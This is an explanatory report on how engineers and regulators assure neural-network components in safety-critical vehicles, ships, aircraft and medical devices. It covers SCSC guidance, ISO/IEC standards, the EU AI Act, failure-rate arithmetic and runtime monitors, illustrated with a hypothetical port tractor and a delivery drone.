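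How much a backup sensor helps depends on how often it misses the same boats as the main sensor. Suppose that the cameras and the radar each miss 2% of small boats. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same boat in one of every 2,500 encounters. But a low wooden boat in rough water is hard to see and also reflects radar weakly. If the radar misses half of the boats that the cameras miss, both fail in one of every 100 encounters. The code requires risk assessments to consider events that affect several systems at once, so a flag state has grounds to ask how often both sensors miss the same boat.

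The code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, such as software updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability. A retrained detector could remain compatible and stable yet recognise fewer small boats. After any software change, the company should also re-evaluate its description of how the ship operates, but the code does not require it to repeat the detection tests. A flag state could make repeating these tests a condition of approval, since the code allows it to impose conditions on a ship's operation.

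The committee could collect some of the missing evidence during the experience-building phase. Its working group is due to design a reporting template in December 2026. If the template covers only accidents and equipment failures, the IMO will learn little about how well detectors work, because a ship can fail to detect many small boats without hitting one. Reports of detection ranges and late detections would provide far more data before the code becomes binding.

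## The Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group and other cross-sector guidance

Flag states, car regulators and the FDA need much the same evidence about learned components, such as miss rates on independent test data, so some engineers have tried to write guidance that applies in every sector. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club has published one set, and ISO and IEC are developing another.

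The Safety-Critical Systems Club is a British network of engineers, researchers, tool suppliers and regulators. It runs seminars and an annual symposium, and its working groups write guidance that anyone may copy and adapt.

Alexander (2018), in *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*, explained that the Safety-Critical Systems Club wanted a group on autonomous systems because existing standards did not deal with them adequately and accepted methods of analysis might be impractical for them. He acknowledged that details and standards differ between sectors, but thought that many of the underlying problems looked similar and that common approaches would probably work. The Club's page for the group is now titled *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* but keeps the same premise.

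### Who writes the guidance, and what authority it has

Anyone can join the group by signing up to its mailing list and accepting its copyright policy. Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) names 33 contributors to the group's current guidance, including people from BAE Systems, Thales, the car-parts maker ZF, the maritime technology company Kongsberg, NHS Digital and several universities. None lists a safety regulator as their employer. The contributors took part as individuals, so their employers have not necessarily endorsed the guidance.

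The guidance has no legal force of its own. The Club accepts no liability and tells readers to rely on their own skill and judgement. The group describes its work as a first step towards "Recognised Good Practice". That status would matter in Britain, where the law generally requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use good practice as a benchmark. If the guidance gained that status, a company that ignored it would have to explain why.

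### Three levels and 44 objectives

The current guidance, SCSC-153B, "Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems", was published in January 2022 and contains 44 objectives at three levels. The table applies them to a hypothetical driverless tractor that moves containers around a port and uses a neural network to detect people and other obstacles in camera images.

| Level | What it covers | Objectives | On the port tractor |
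|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | What the whole system should and should not do | 14 | The tractor, its surroundings and the people near it |
| Autonomy architecture | How the system copes with faults and errors in the learned component | 11 | Camera health checks, backup sensors and data recording |
| Computation | How the learned component turns an input into an output | 19 | The network, its training images, its code and its processor |

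Each objective is a single sentence that states an outcome, followed by a discussion of why it matters and examples of how a developer might achieve it. The examples are optional, and the group does not claim that they are the best methods. Developers must provide evidence that they have met each objective. Many objectives contain words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and developers must explain and justify how they interpreted these words for their own system.

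The group assumes that developers already follow ordinary safety standards, so it concentrates on autonomy and machine learning. It leaves out legal requirements, staff competence and company management. Uber's lack of a safety department before the Tempe crash would therefore be outside its scope. But one of the group's objectives requires that any safety task given to people be reasonable, which would cover Uber's reliance on one operator to watch the road for hours. The group also asks whether someone walking beside a bicycle should be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist, a distinction that mattered in the Tempe crash.

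### Three objectives applied to the port tractor

One platform objective is "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined." For the tractor, this could mean that it always stops before reaching a person in its path. Suppose that it travels at 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres per second, takes one second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is:

6.9 × 1 + 6.9² / (2 × 2) ≈ 19 metres

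The network must therefore detect people from more than 19 metres away. At 15 km/h the tractor would need only about 9 metres, so the developers could compensate for a weaker detector by lowering the speed limit. They must also define a safe state. The group points out that a stationary vehicle may still be in danger, for example on a level crossing, and a port tractor should not stop on the rails of a moving crane.

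At the computation level, the group requires that "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." It suggests that developers study the data with experts in the field and look at typical, unusual and rare examples. For example, dock workers might point out that people crouch to release the locks that hold containers in place. If only a dozen images out of 200,000 show this, the developers know they need more like them.

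The group recommends testing with images that should count as showing a person, images that might, and images that definitely should not. The tractor's developers could use a worker in plain view, a worker half hidden by a container, and an empty lane with a high-visibility jacket hanging on a fence.

The group assumes that even the best learned component will make far more errors than conventional safety-critical software. One of its architecture objectives is therefore "Incorrect computation outputs are tolerated." It describes three possible designs:

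- A conventional program checks the network's output and runs the network again if the output looks wrong.
- Several networks process the same scene, and the system combines their answers.
- A simple conventional system provides safe but slow operation, and a switch decides when the network may take control.

The tractor could use the last of these, driving at walking pace and stopping for anything a laser scanner detects. The network would allow it to drive faster and not stop for harmless objects, such as a blowing plastic sheet. But the switch has to detect when the network is wrong, which is difficult if the network has failed to detect someone. The scanner could remain active at full speed and force a stop, but it would then need a range of at least 19 metres. If its beam is a metre above the ground, it could also miss a crouching worker whom the network has missed.

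The group also wants the system to cope with inputs unlike its training data. The simplest check it describes is to store the lowest and highest values of each input in that data and reject anything outside them. Suppose the tractor's data range from bright sun to near darkness, and from dry weather to heavy rain, but include no heavy rain at night. Heavy rain at night is within both ranges, so the check accepts it. The group acknowledges that such gaps exist and describes more complicated checks, including a second model trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Developers would then have to show that the second model works.

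After the tractor enters service, its developers will probably retrain the network. The group suggests testing each new version in a fixed set of situations and requiring a minimum performance in each, similar to the acceptance tests in the FDA's change control plans. It acknowledges that a new version could still be worse in rare situations, and asks for a structured argument that the benefit is worth the risk. A port with 50 tractors could try the update on a few first, but the rest would meanwhile run the old version with its known faults.

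### Grading the effort

DO-178C drops some objectives at lower assurance levels. The group instead keeps all 44 objectives for every system and varies the effort and evidence required. As an illustration, it suggests activities for each computation objective at two levels, "Basic" and "Very High". Basic is for components of little consequence, such as a network that a high-integrity system monitors.

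| Activity | Basic | Very High |
|---|---|---|
| Document how the team acquired the data | Yes | Yes |
| Check that the data include rare but important events | No | Yes |
| Measure performance on an entirely independent data set | No | Yes |
| Standard for the conventional software | DO-178C Level D or similar | DO-178C Level A or similar |

The tractor's network might qualify for Basic if the laser scanner could stop the tractor by itself. But at Basic the developers could skip the check for rare events, and so never notice that the images contain few crouching workers. This would be dangerous if the scanner missed those workers too. A developer who uses the scanner to justify less work on the network should first show that the two have different weaknesses. The group has less confidence in these tables than in the objectives.

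At higher levels, developers should also record any plausible technique they decided not to use and explain why. This gives an independent reviewer specific decisions to challenge, even without a fixed list of techniques.

### Changes since 2019

The group published the first version of its guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore, Banks et al., 2019), five months after Alexander wrote the group's terms of reference. This "draft for discussion" covered only the computation level, because the group wanted comments on one level before it wrote the others.

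Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) added objectives for the platform and the architecture, and allowed developers to argue that an objective did not apply to their system. The 2022 version removed that option, so developers may argue at most that an objective needs only superficial treatment. It also added the grading scheme and advice on reinforcement learning, and deleted one objective that others already covered.

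Alexander planned to update the guidance every year. The group published versions in 2019, 2020 and 2022, and the 2022 version is still the one on its page. That version is older than ISO/PAS 8800, the MASS Code and the draft UN regulation on automated driving.

### Evidence that the objectives work

The Safety Critical Systems Club's *SCSC Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG)*, a draft leaflet for the second version, claims that developers were already using the guidance in safety cases for various systems. The 2022 version says that experience from "a number of projects" led the group to clarify one objective and delete another. Neither document names the projects or reports whether the objectives revealed hazards that other methods had missed.

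The group acknowledges that the objectives are not yet "proven through use" and rest more on theory than on practice. It also says that in many cases nobody knows how best to meet an objective, or how to show that they have met it.

Its main check so far has been to compare the objectives with other documents, including UL 4600, AMLAS and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. A comparison can reveal a missing topic, but not a mistake that all the documents share. The documents are also not completely independent, because Hawkins helped develop AMLAS and contributed to SCSC-153B.

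### Data as a source of hazard

The Club also has a working group on data, which first met in January 2013, according to the Club's *Data Safety Initiative*. Its members were concerned that safety standards paid too little attention to data, although data had contributed to several incidents. The Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), now in version 4.0, gives examples such as aircraft attempting to take off from the wrong runway, ships running aground and patients receiving too much radiation.

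The guidance covers all safety-related data, including maps, maintenance records and training images. It lists properties that data may need, and treats the loss of a property as a possible hazard. For the port tractor, some of these losses might be:

| Property | Example of its loss |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The training images show nobody crouching |
| Timeliness | The map does not show a walkway that opened last week |
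| Consistency | The scanner reports distances in feet, but the software expects metres |
| Fidelity | Simulated rain does not blur the image as real rain does |
| Traceability | Nobody can tell which images a careless contractor labelled |

With the mistake in units, the scanner would report a person 19 metres away as 62, and the software would read this as 62 metres. The tractor would then brake too late, even if every component were working as designed.

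A team identifies the risks that data create, analyses them, decides which are acceptable and treats the rest. For the tractor's map, the team would ask who relies on it and what could happen if it were out of date. It might then require the tractor to slow down whenever the map is more than a day old. The team can also give data an assurance level, which serves a similar purpose to a SIL.

Six principles underlie this process. Under the first five, a team must:

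1. define safety requirements for the data, based on how the data could contribute to hazards
2. preserve the intent of those requirements as it breaks them down into more detail
3. satisfy them
4. find and reduce any other hazards that arise from the system's use of the data
5. match its confidence in all this to the risk

These closely resemble the software principles that Hawkins and two colleagues proposed in 2013. The sixth requires the team to maintain the others whenever it changes the data or reuses it elsewhere. This matters when a port buys a detector trained at another port, where the lighting and work clothes may differ.

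The data guidance is stricter in form than SCSC-153B because it defines what an organisation must do to claim conformance. "Shall" marks a compulsory item, and an organisation may depart from a "should" only if it understands, documents and approves the consequences. If a formal standard has its own objectives for data, these normally take precedence.

For a learned component, this process covers the training data but not what the network learned from them. A team could have a complete, accurate and well-documented set of images and still train a network that recognises workers mainly by their orange jackets. The working group plans more advice on machine learning and large language models.

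### IEC 61508 and artificial intelligence

A port operator would probably expect the tractor's emergency stop to meet IEC 61508 or a machinery standard based on it. The current edition of IEC 61508 lists using AI to correct faults in a table of software design techniques, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. At SIL 1 it makes no recommendation for or against.

This entry covers systems that predict and correct faults using rules, though engineers often treat it as advice against AI in general. Engineers could derive such rules from the specification and check them against it, but a network trained on images has no such rules. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after giving reasons and getting the assessor's agreement. The standard therefore neither forbids the tractor's detector nor explains how to assess it.

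The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a more useful starting point. It sorts AI by how the system uses it, and separately by how well existing methods can assure it. The usage levels are below, again with examples from the port.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | Triggers the emergency stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but does not make its decisions | Diagnoses faults in the braking system |
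| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Generates code for the emergency stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not make such decisions | Helps design the brake diagnostics |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | Chooses routes, and so affects how often the emergency stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety system and separated well enough not to affect it | Predicts when to order new tyres |

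The same network could move from A1 to C if the designers used a laser scanner for the emergency stop and the network only for slowing down early. The safety argument would then depend less on the network, but the scanner would have to meet the required SIL without it.

The report also divides AI into three classes. For Class I, engineers can use existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs, such as robustness, and find other methods to demonstrate them. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

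The tractor's detector would be in Class II at best. Its developers would have to argue that their data checks, tests and monitoring reduce the risk enough. If an assessor disagreed, the detector would in effect be in Class III, and the report offers no way to certify it for the emergency stop. The classes organise the argument, but developers and assessors can still disagree about whether the available methods are good enough.

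TR 5469 is informative, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. At a Club seminar in Brussels in October 2025, Mathias Verbeke of KU Leuven called it useful but said engineers needed more detailed technical specifications. Safety Systems' *Seminar* (2026) also reports his wider criticism that the standards being written for the EU AI Act explain what to do and why, but are vague about how to do it.

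ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and worked examples, and it was still in draft in 2025. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements that people can cite in contracts and assessments. But ISO and IEC use this type of document when a subject is still developing or they cannot yet get enough agreement for a full standard.

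### Voluntary guidance and binding standards

The Club's main advantage is speed. Its first objectives for machine learning appeared five years before TR 5469. Speakers at the Brussels seminar said a standard typically takes about ten years to develop. The Club could publish sooner because its members did not need national committees to agree and could call an early version a draft. But a small group of volunteers may stop updating its work. The data group has issued a new version for every symposium since 2015, while the autonomy group has not kept to its yearly plan.

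The Club's guidance is also broad enough that one set of objectives can apply to a tractor, a ship or a medical scanner, but it cannot set a miss rate or a number of test images that would suit all three. A standard for a single sector could set such figures, although most of those written so far for learned components, including the draft of ED-324, leave them to the developer.

The clearest advantage of a formal standard is authority. Most standards are voluntary until a law, regulator or contract requires them, but regulators and customers know how to use them. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company that follows the official European standards for high-risk systems will be presumed to comply with the law. An assessor can also refuse a certificate to a company that departs from a standard without good reason, whereas no one has that power under SCSC-153B unless a customer writes it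 into a contract.

Legal authority is of limited use until the detailed standards exist. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and speakers in Brussels warned that the timetable for the standards was tight. The EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's report on the change in July 2026.

Alexander expected the Club's group to continue until formal standards caught up with its guidance, which they have not yet done for the port tractor. Its developers could use IEC 61508 for the brakes and scanner, TR 5469 to describe the network's role, and the Club's objectives as a checklist for the network. They would still have to decide how often the network may miss a person and persuade an assessor to accept that rate, because none of these documents sets one.

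## What the sectors share, where they differ, and whether the gaps can be closed

The port tractor's developers have to choose an acceptable miss rate themselves, and so do most developers in the four main sectors. The table compares how those sectors deal with software and learned components.

| | Aircraft | Cars | Medical devices | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the authority approves** | The aircraft, engine or propeller | The type of vehicle; in the US, nothing before sale | The device, for a stated use | The ship and its more critical systems |
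| **Basis of the severity grade** | Worst effect of a failure (DAL A to E) | Injury, exposure and controllability (ASIL A to D) | Worst harm after outside safeguards (class A to C) | How directly a failure leads to danger (category I to III) |
| **Requirements for training data** | None in DO-178C; detailed in EASA's guidance and the ED-324 draft | None in ISO 26262; a data life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 | None in IEC 62304; the FDA mainly judges results on patients | None in UR E22; some in Bureau Veritas' guidelines |
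| **Use of learned components** | Agreed method for one advisory Level D function; ED-324 draft stops at Level C | On the road, including in driverless taxis | Diagnosis without a clinician since 2018 | No specific limit; category I normally goes unchecked |
| **Changes to the model** | Impact analysis and repeated verification | Impact analysis, and monitoring after sale | New FDA review, or a plan the FDA authorised in advance | Impact analysis; the society usually checks records once a year |
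| **Who checks** | FAA or EASA | The manufacturer in the US; a government authority under the draft UN regulation | FDA, or a notified body in the EU | Classification society and flag state |
| **Legal force** | Certification is compulsory; ED-324 is a draft | ISO standards and UL 4600 are voluntary; the UN regulation could apply from 2027 | Authorisation is compulsory; FDA guidance is not binding | Class rules bind ships in class; the MASS Code is voluntary |

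The main software standard in each sector has no specific requirements for training data. Newer documents have them, but most are drafts or voluntary. Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close, because one sector has already written what another lacks. For example, a classification society could require suppliers to set a pass mark before they retrain a model, as the FDA does in its change control plans. The committee revising IEC 62304 could adopt a data life cycle like the one in ISO/PAS 8800.

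No sector approves a neural network on its own, for every use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers because software's hazards depend on where and how people use it. A supplier therefore cannot have a pedestrian detector certified once and then sell it as safe for any vehicle.

Regulators also get involved at different times. The FAA usually joins early in development and NHTSA near the end, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Early involvement is especially useful for a learned component, because a gap in the data requirements is much easier to correct before the developers collect the data.

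### Why integrity levels do not convert

Level A is the strictest grade in aviation, but ASIL A is the least strict ASIL for cars and class A is the least strict class for medical devices, so the letters alone can be misleading.

The grades also measure different things. Suppose a supplier develops a pedestrian detector to ASIL A for a car. The grade is low partly because the driver can usually brake in time. If a port operator fits the detector to a driverless tractor, that reason no longer applies, although the detector and the possible injury are the same. Safeguards outside the software can lower a medical class, and a ship category depends on how quickly a failure becomes dangerous. A grade without its hazard analysis is therefore a poor guide to how bad a failure could be elsewhere.

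Each grade also requires different work. DAL C software needs tests that run every statement. Class C medical software needs a detailed design but has no coverage target, so a record of class C compliance would not give an aviation assessor the coverage evidence that DAL C requires.

Failure rates don't provide a common scale either. IEC 61508 attaches a rate to each SIL, while DO-178C explicitly attaches none to its levels. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) offers a rough scale on which weak assurance supports a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest assurance 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance 10⁻⁹. It places DALs C and D and SILs 1 to 3 in the weak-to-modest range, but calls these allocations speculative. A supplier entering a new sector can reuse test results if the conditions match, but must redo the hazard analysis and derive the new grade from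 it.

### Why the sectors differ

One cause is the number of products in service. Suppose a function fails dangerously once in 10 million hours. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet will have about one failure every three years. If 10 million cars each drive 300 hours a year, they will have 300 failures a year.

People may not tolerate as many road deaths from software as they do from human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Reducing this to one death per billion miles would mean about 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour at an average of 30 mph. They also quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, compared with about 3,200 from all traffic. If the public expects driverless cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human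 drivers, the target is roughly as strict as the one for aircraft, or stricter.

Another cause is who can step in, and how quickly. Airline pilots practise handling failures, but most drivers do not. SMIRK, the experimental braking system, starts looking for a pedestrian less than four seconds before a collision. In the head-on encounter between two ships, a master had a few minutes at most. A patient whose retinal disease goes undetected usually has months before losing sight, so another examination may find it in time.

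Some products can also reach a safe state much more easily than others. The retinal-screening system can withhold a result and a car can often stop, but a ship without its engine may drift into danger. An airliner has to keep flying until it can land, so the fallback for its flight controls must itself be able to control the aircraft.

These differences help explain why a learned component could diagnose patients without a clinician before one could control an airliner. Medical developers can also run clinical trials, which can provide enough evidence for a modest target such as IDx-DR's, though a trial of a few hundred patients could not support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

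Testing a driverless car on public roads is also an experiment on people, most of whom have not agreed to take part. The National Academies recommend wider use of something like institutional review boards, the committees that review medical experiments before they start and at intervals afterwards. Such a committee could have asked Uber how an operator in its Arizona tests was supposed to stay attentive for hours, and asked again when Uber went from two operators per car to one.

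### How the EU AI Act treats each sector

The EU AI Act applies to all these sectors but imposes direct duties on only some manufacturers. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. Annex I of the Act lists those laws in two sections. Manufacturers of products covered by Section A must themselves meet the Act's requirements, which include risk management, good-quality training and test data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

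Almost none of those duties apply to products in Section B. Instead, the European Commission must consider the requirements when it writes rules for the sector. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed parts of this arrangement in July 2026.

| Product | Section | Effect of the AI Act | Change under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A | Manufacturers must meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028 | Later start; the Commission can remove duties that device law already covers |
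| Aircraft | B | The Commission must take the requirements into account in aviation rules | The duty covers seven more articles of the aviation regulation |
| Cars | B | The same for vehicle rules | No amendment to vehicle law |
| Marine equipment | B | The same for marine-equipment rules | No amendment to marine law |
| Machinery | Moved from A to B | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law | These must apply by 2 August 2028 |

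The Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amended the EU's civil aviation regulation. The Omnibus describes its additions as a technical correction and leaves the existing certification authorities in charge. An aircraft maker that uses a neural network therefore deals with EASA's rules, such as the 2025 proposal described earlier, and not directly with the Act's data requirements.

The wording for machinery is stronger than for aviation. The Commission must make sure that the machinery rules "reflect" the high-risk requirements, and it has a deadline, whereas for aviation it only has to take those requirements into account, and the amendments set no date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the Omnibus, describes the protection for machinery as relocated, not dropped, which is fair only if the Commission writes the new rules on time.

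The Omnibus also clarifies what counts as a safety component. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from a European transport-technology partnership, says the clarification separates route optimisation and driver comfort from safety-critical controls. A system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even if the manufacturer calls it a convenience.

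### The argument over medical devices

Medical devices nearly moved to Section B as well. The Commission proposed the move in December 2025 as part of a wider revision of device law meant to reduce the burden on manufacturers, according to a European Parliament summary (2025). The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that devices would have stayed within the Act's scope without having to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could have added specific rules later.

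The campaign group Health Action International objected, warning in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful duties that came with it. Manufacturers wanted to avoid meeting two sets of rules. MedTech Europe, their trade association, reports that Parliament supported a single route through device law, but that the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of rules. On 7 May 2026 the two institutions agreed to leave medical devices in Section A, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

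The outcome matters because the AI Act directly requires suitable training, validation and test data, and IEC 62304 does not. But a retinal-screening system on sale before August 2028 will generally be exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly. If retraining counts as a significant change, a manufacturer that retrains its system to fix a known weakness will lose the exemption, which gives it a reason to leave the weakness alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

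On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public-health committee backed the removal of duplicate duties for AI medical devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants the Commission to write rules specifically for these devices and proposes that some updates no longer require a full reassessment, which would bring the EU closer to the FDA's approach. This is only a committee's position, and the Council would have to agree to any change.

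### Whether test results can replace understanding

Whichever law applies, engineers still dispute what evidence would be good enough for a learned component. Both sides accept that testing alone cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but they disagree about what other evidence developers can offer.

Bloomfield and Rushby begin with conventional software. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours. But reviewers of conventional software have also examined its design. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if reviewers are 95% confident the software contains no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely.

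A short calculation shows why. A program without faults never fails, so only the remaining 5% matters. Suppose that a faulty program has a probability *x* of surviving the *n*-hour test, and that its failure rate is constant. For a program that has passed the test, the probability of a failure in the next 10*n* hours is:

0.05 × *x*(1 − *x*¹⁰) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

This probability is highest when *x* is about 0.79, where it reaches only 3.6%. The system therefore has at least a 96% chance of running for another 10*n* hours, whatever the faulty program's failure rate. Most of that confidence comes from the design review, and the test adds a little more.

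An aircraft maker can use this to expand its fleet in stages. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. The hours flown that year then support a larger fleet the next year. Philip Koopman, who contributed to UL 4600, accepts this reasoning when it starts from justified confidence in the design, but not when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience.

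Reviewers cannot start from the same point with a learned component, because they cannot review its weights as they would code. A pedestrian detector with a measured miss rate of 1% certainly has faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want safety to rest on conventional components around the network. They consider proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI speculative. Researchers have linked some concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this is still far from the understanding that assurance requires.

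Dmitriev and colleagues, ED-324 and the FDA all rely more on data, development records and test results when the required failure rate is moderate. The arithmetic supports this approach up to a point. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that a failure probability is at most 10⁻³ takes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, which is feasible for many products, but 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million.

Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree. They accept that tests and operational experience, with some analysis of the assumptions, can make a plausible case when criticality is modest. But they warn that even a claim of 10⁻³ is demanding, because testers must sample randomly from real use, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. The cases support this warning. IDx-DR did worse in clinics than in the laboratory, and SMIRK had trouble detecting a construction worker, which its average detection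 rate did not show.

The 95% confidence in a conventional design is itself a judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how dependable good practice makes software. Aviation's long record supports that judgement for its own software, but developers who follow a less demanding standard cannot simply rely on that record.

Experience in service can strengthen either case. Aviation regulators investigate incidents and order repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which repairs greatly improve long-term safety, even if some are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying. The model may apply less well to neural networks, because retraining can introduce new failures.

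### What the National Academies recommend

The National Academies do not reject learned components. They credit governments with meaningful progress but find that existing measures alone cannot meet the strict demands of safety-critical systems. They call for new standards, regulations and test methods, some for all sectors and some for individual ones, and for the two kinds to fit together.

They also want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before people use it widely, instead of leaving investigators to find the problems after accidents. Medical and aviation regulators already work largely this way, so the change would be greatest for American cars. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as proof, and Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with supporters of data-based evidence about that.

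The Academies are also cautious about relying on human backup. They note that medical AI often advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, but that many safety-critical systems have to be safe without human intervention. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*, a 2026 preprint, points to the same difficulty. It proposes 20 assurance principles and reports that practitioners who discussed them at a workshop found serious gaps in data governance, explainability and the way people work with autonomous systems. The workshop tested whether experts found the principles sensible, not whether the principles made any product safer.

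### How a runtime monitor works

If nobody can show that a network is reliable enough, engineers can use a runtime monitor, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, to limit the harm the network can do.

Suppose that a neural network steers a delivery drone, which must stay inside a fixed area. The monitor is a small conventional program with its own satellite-navigation receiver:

1. The network chooses a direction and speed.
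2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed from its own receiver.
3. It calculates how much distance the drone needs to stop.
4. If the drone is about to come too close to the boundary, the monitor disconnects the network, stops the drone and brings it back with a conventional autopilot.

If the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the monitor takes half a second to act and the drone slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs:

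20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 60 metres

With another 5 metres for navigation errors, the monitor must act 65 metres from the boundary, regardless of why the network flew the drone there. Engineers can write complete requirements for the monitor, trace them to its code and verify it like any other program. However, the drone cannot fly at full speed in the outer 65 metres of its area.

The safety argument now depends mainly on the monitor, the autopilot and the receiver's accuracy. It covers only this one hazard, so the drone could still hit a crane inside the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby note that F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses this type of design.

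### Why two small failure rates may not multiply

Suppose that a model fails dangerously in one situation out of 1,000, and that its monitor misses one dangerous situation out of 1,000. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that the product fails once in a million. The correct calculation is:

P(product fails) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model has failed)

The second probability is 10⁻³ only if the failures are independent.

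| Share of the model's failures that the monitor misses | Failure probability of the product |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent failures) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% (the same situations defeat both) | 10⁻³ |

Even without a direct link between the two components, a shared difficulty can spoil the result. Suppose that 1% of situations are foggy. The model and the monitor each fail in 10% of foggy situations and never fail otherwise, so each still fails once in 1,000 situations overall. If their failures are independent of each other within the fog, the probability that both fail is:

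0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

That is 100 times worse than simple multiplication suggests. In general, the rate at which the model and monitor fail together is the product of their separate failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how much they find the same situations difficult. The covariance can also be negative. If the monitor used a radar that worked well in fog, both could fail together in fewer than one in a million situations. Designers should therefore choose a monitor that is strong where the model is weak, even if another monitor fails less often on average.

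Testing cannot easily establish independence. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's failures, engineers would have to see it catch 3,000 failures without missing any. If the model fails once in 1,000 trials, this takes about 3 million trials, as many as it would take to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ for the whole product directly. It is more practical to show that the monitor misses fewer than about 10% of failures, which requires it to catch 30 out of 30. That would take about 30,000 trials and support a failure rate of roughly 10⁻⁴ for the product.

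A very simple monitor allows a better argument. Reviewers may be able to justify a high level of confidence that it contains no faults at all, in which case it never misses. The product can then fail only if the monitor is faulty and the model also fails:

P(product fails) ≤ P(model fails) × P(monitor has a fault)

This assumes that the model is no less reliable when the monitor is faulty, but not that the two components fail in different situations. Engineers have to count hardware failures separately. Reviewers who are 95% confident in the monitor can claim 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the product. To claim 10⁻⁶, they would need to be 99.9% confident in the monitor's requirements as well as its code.

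### Functions with no simple monitor

The drone's monitor works because a receiver can measure the drone's position. A monitor for a pedestrian detector would have to determine whether a pedestrian is there, which is the problem the network was meant to solve. If the monitor relies on the network's own list of nearby objects, it cannot protect anyone missing from that list.

| Function | Available check | What the check can miss |
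|---|---|---|
| Predicting faults in a ship's engine | Conventional shutdown for low oil pressure | Faults that do damage before the pressure falls |
| Detecting people near a port tractor | Laser scanner | A person crouching below the beam |
| Braking for pedestrians | Radar that brakes for any large object ahead | People approaching from the side |
| Screening for retinal disease | Check of photograph quality | Disease that the network overlooks in a good photograph |
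| Reading runway signs | Comparison with a second network | Signs that both networks misread |

Simple emergency braking is the closest thing to a conventional monitor for a driverless car. A US rule will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. A monitor that brakes for every unidentified object would also cause many unnecessary emergency stops, the problem that led Uber to suppress braking.

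Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between a car's main system and its emergency brakes, similar to one used in nuclear plants. A reactor has a normal control system, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers assure to the highest level. The car's middle layer could be a second AI system with its own sensors or software. If the main system classified an object as an empty cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the middle layer could treat it as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early.

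If the emergency brakes would otherwise act once every 1,000 hours and the middle layer prevents 95% of those events, the brakes would act once every 20,000 hours, which passengers might accept. The middle layer needs only modest assurance because the safety claim still depends on the brakes. This arrangement makes a crude monitor more tolerable, but it does not give strong assurance against collisions that the brakes cannot prevent.

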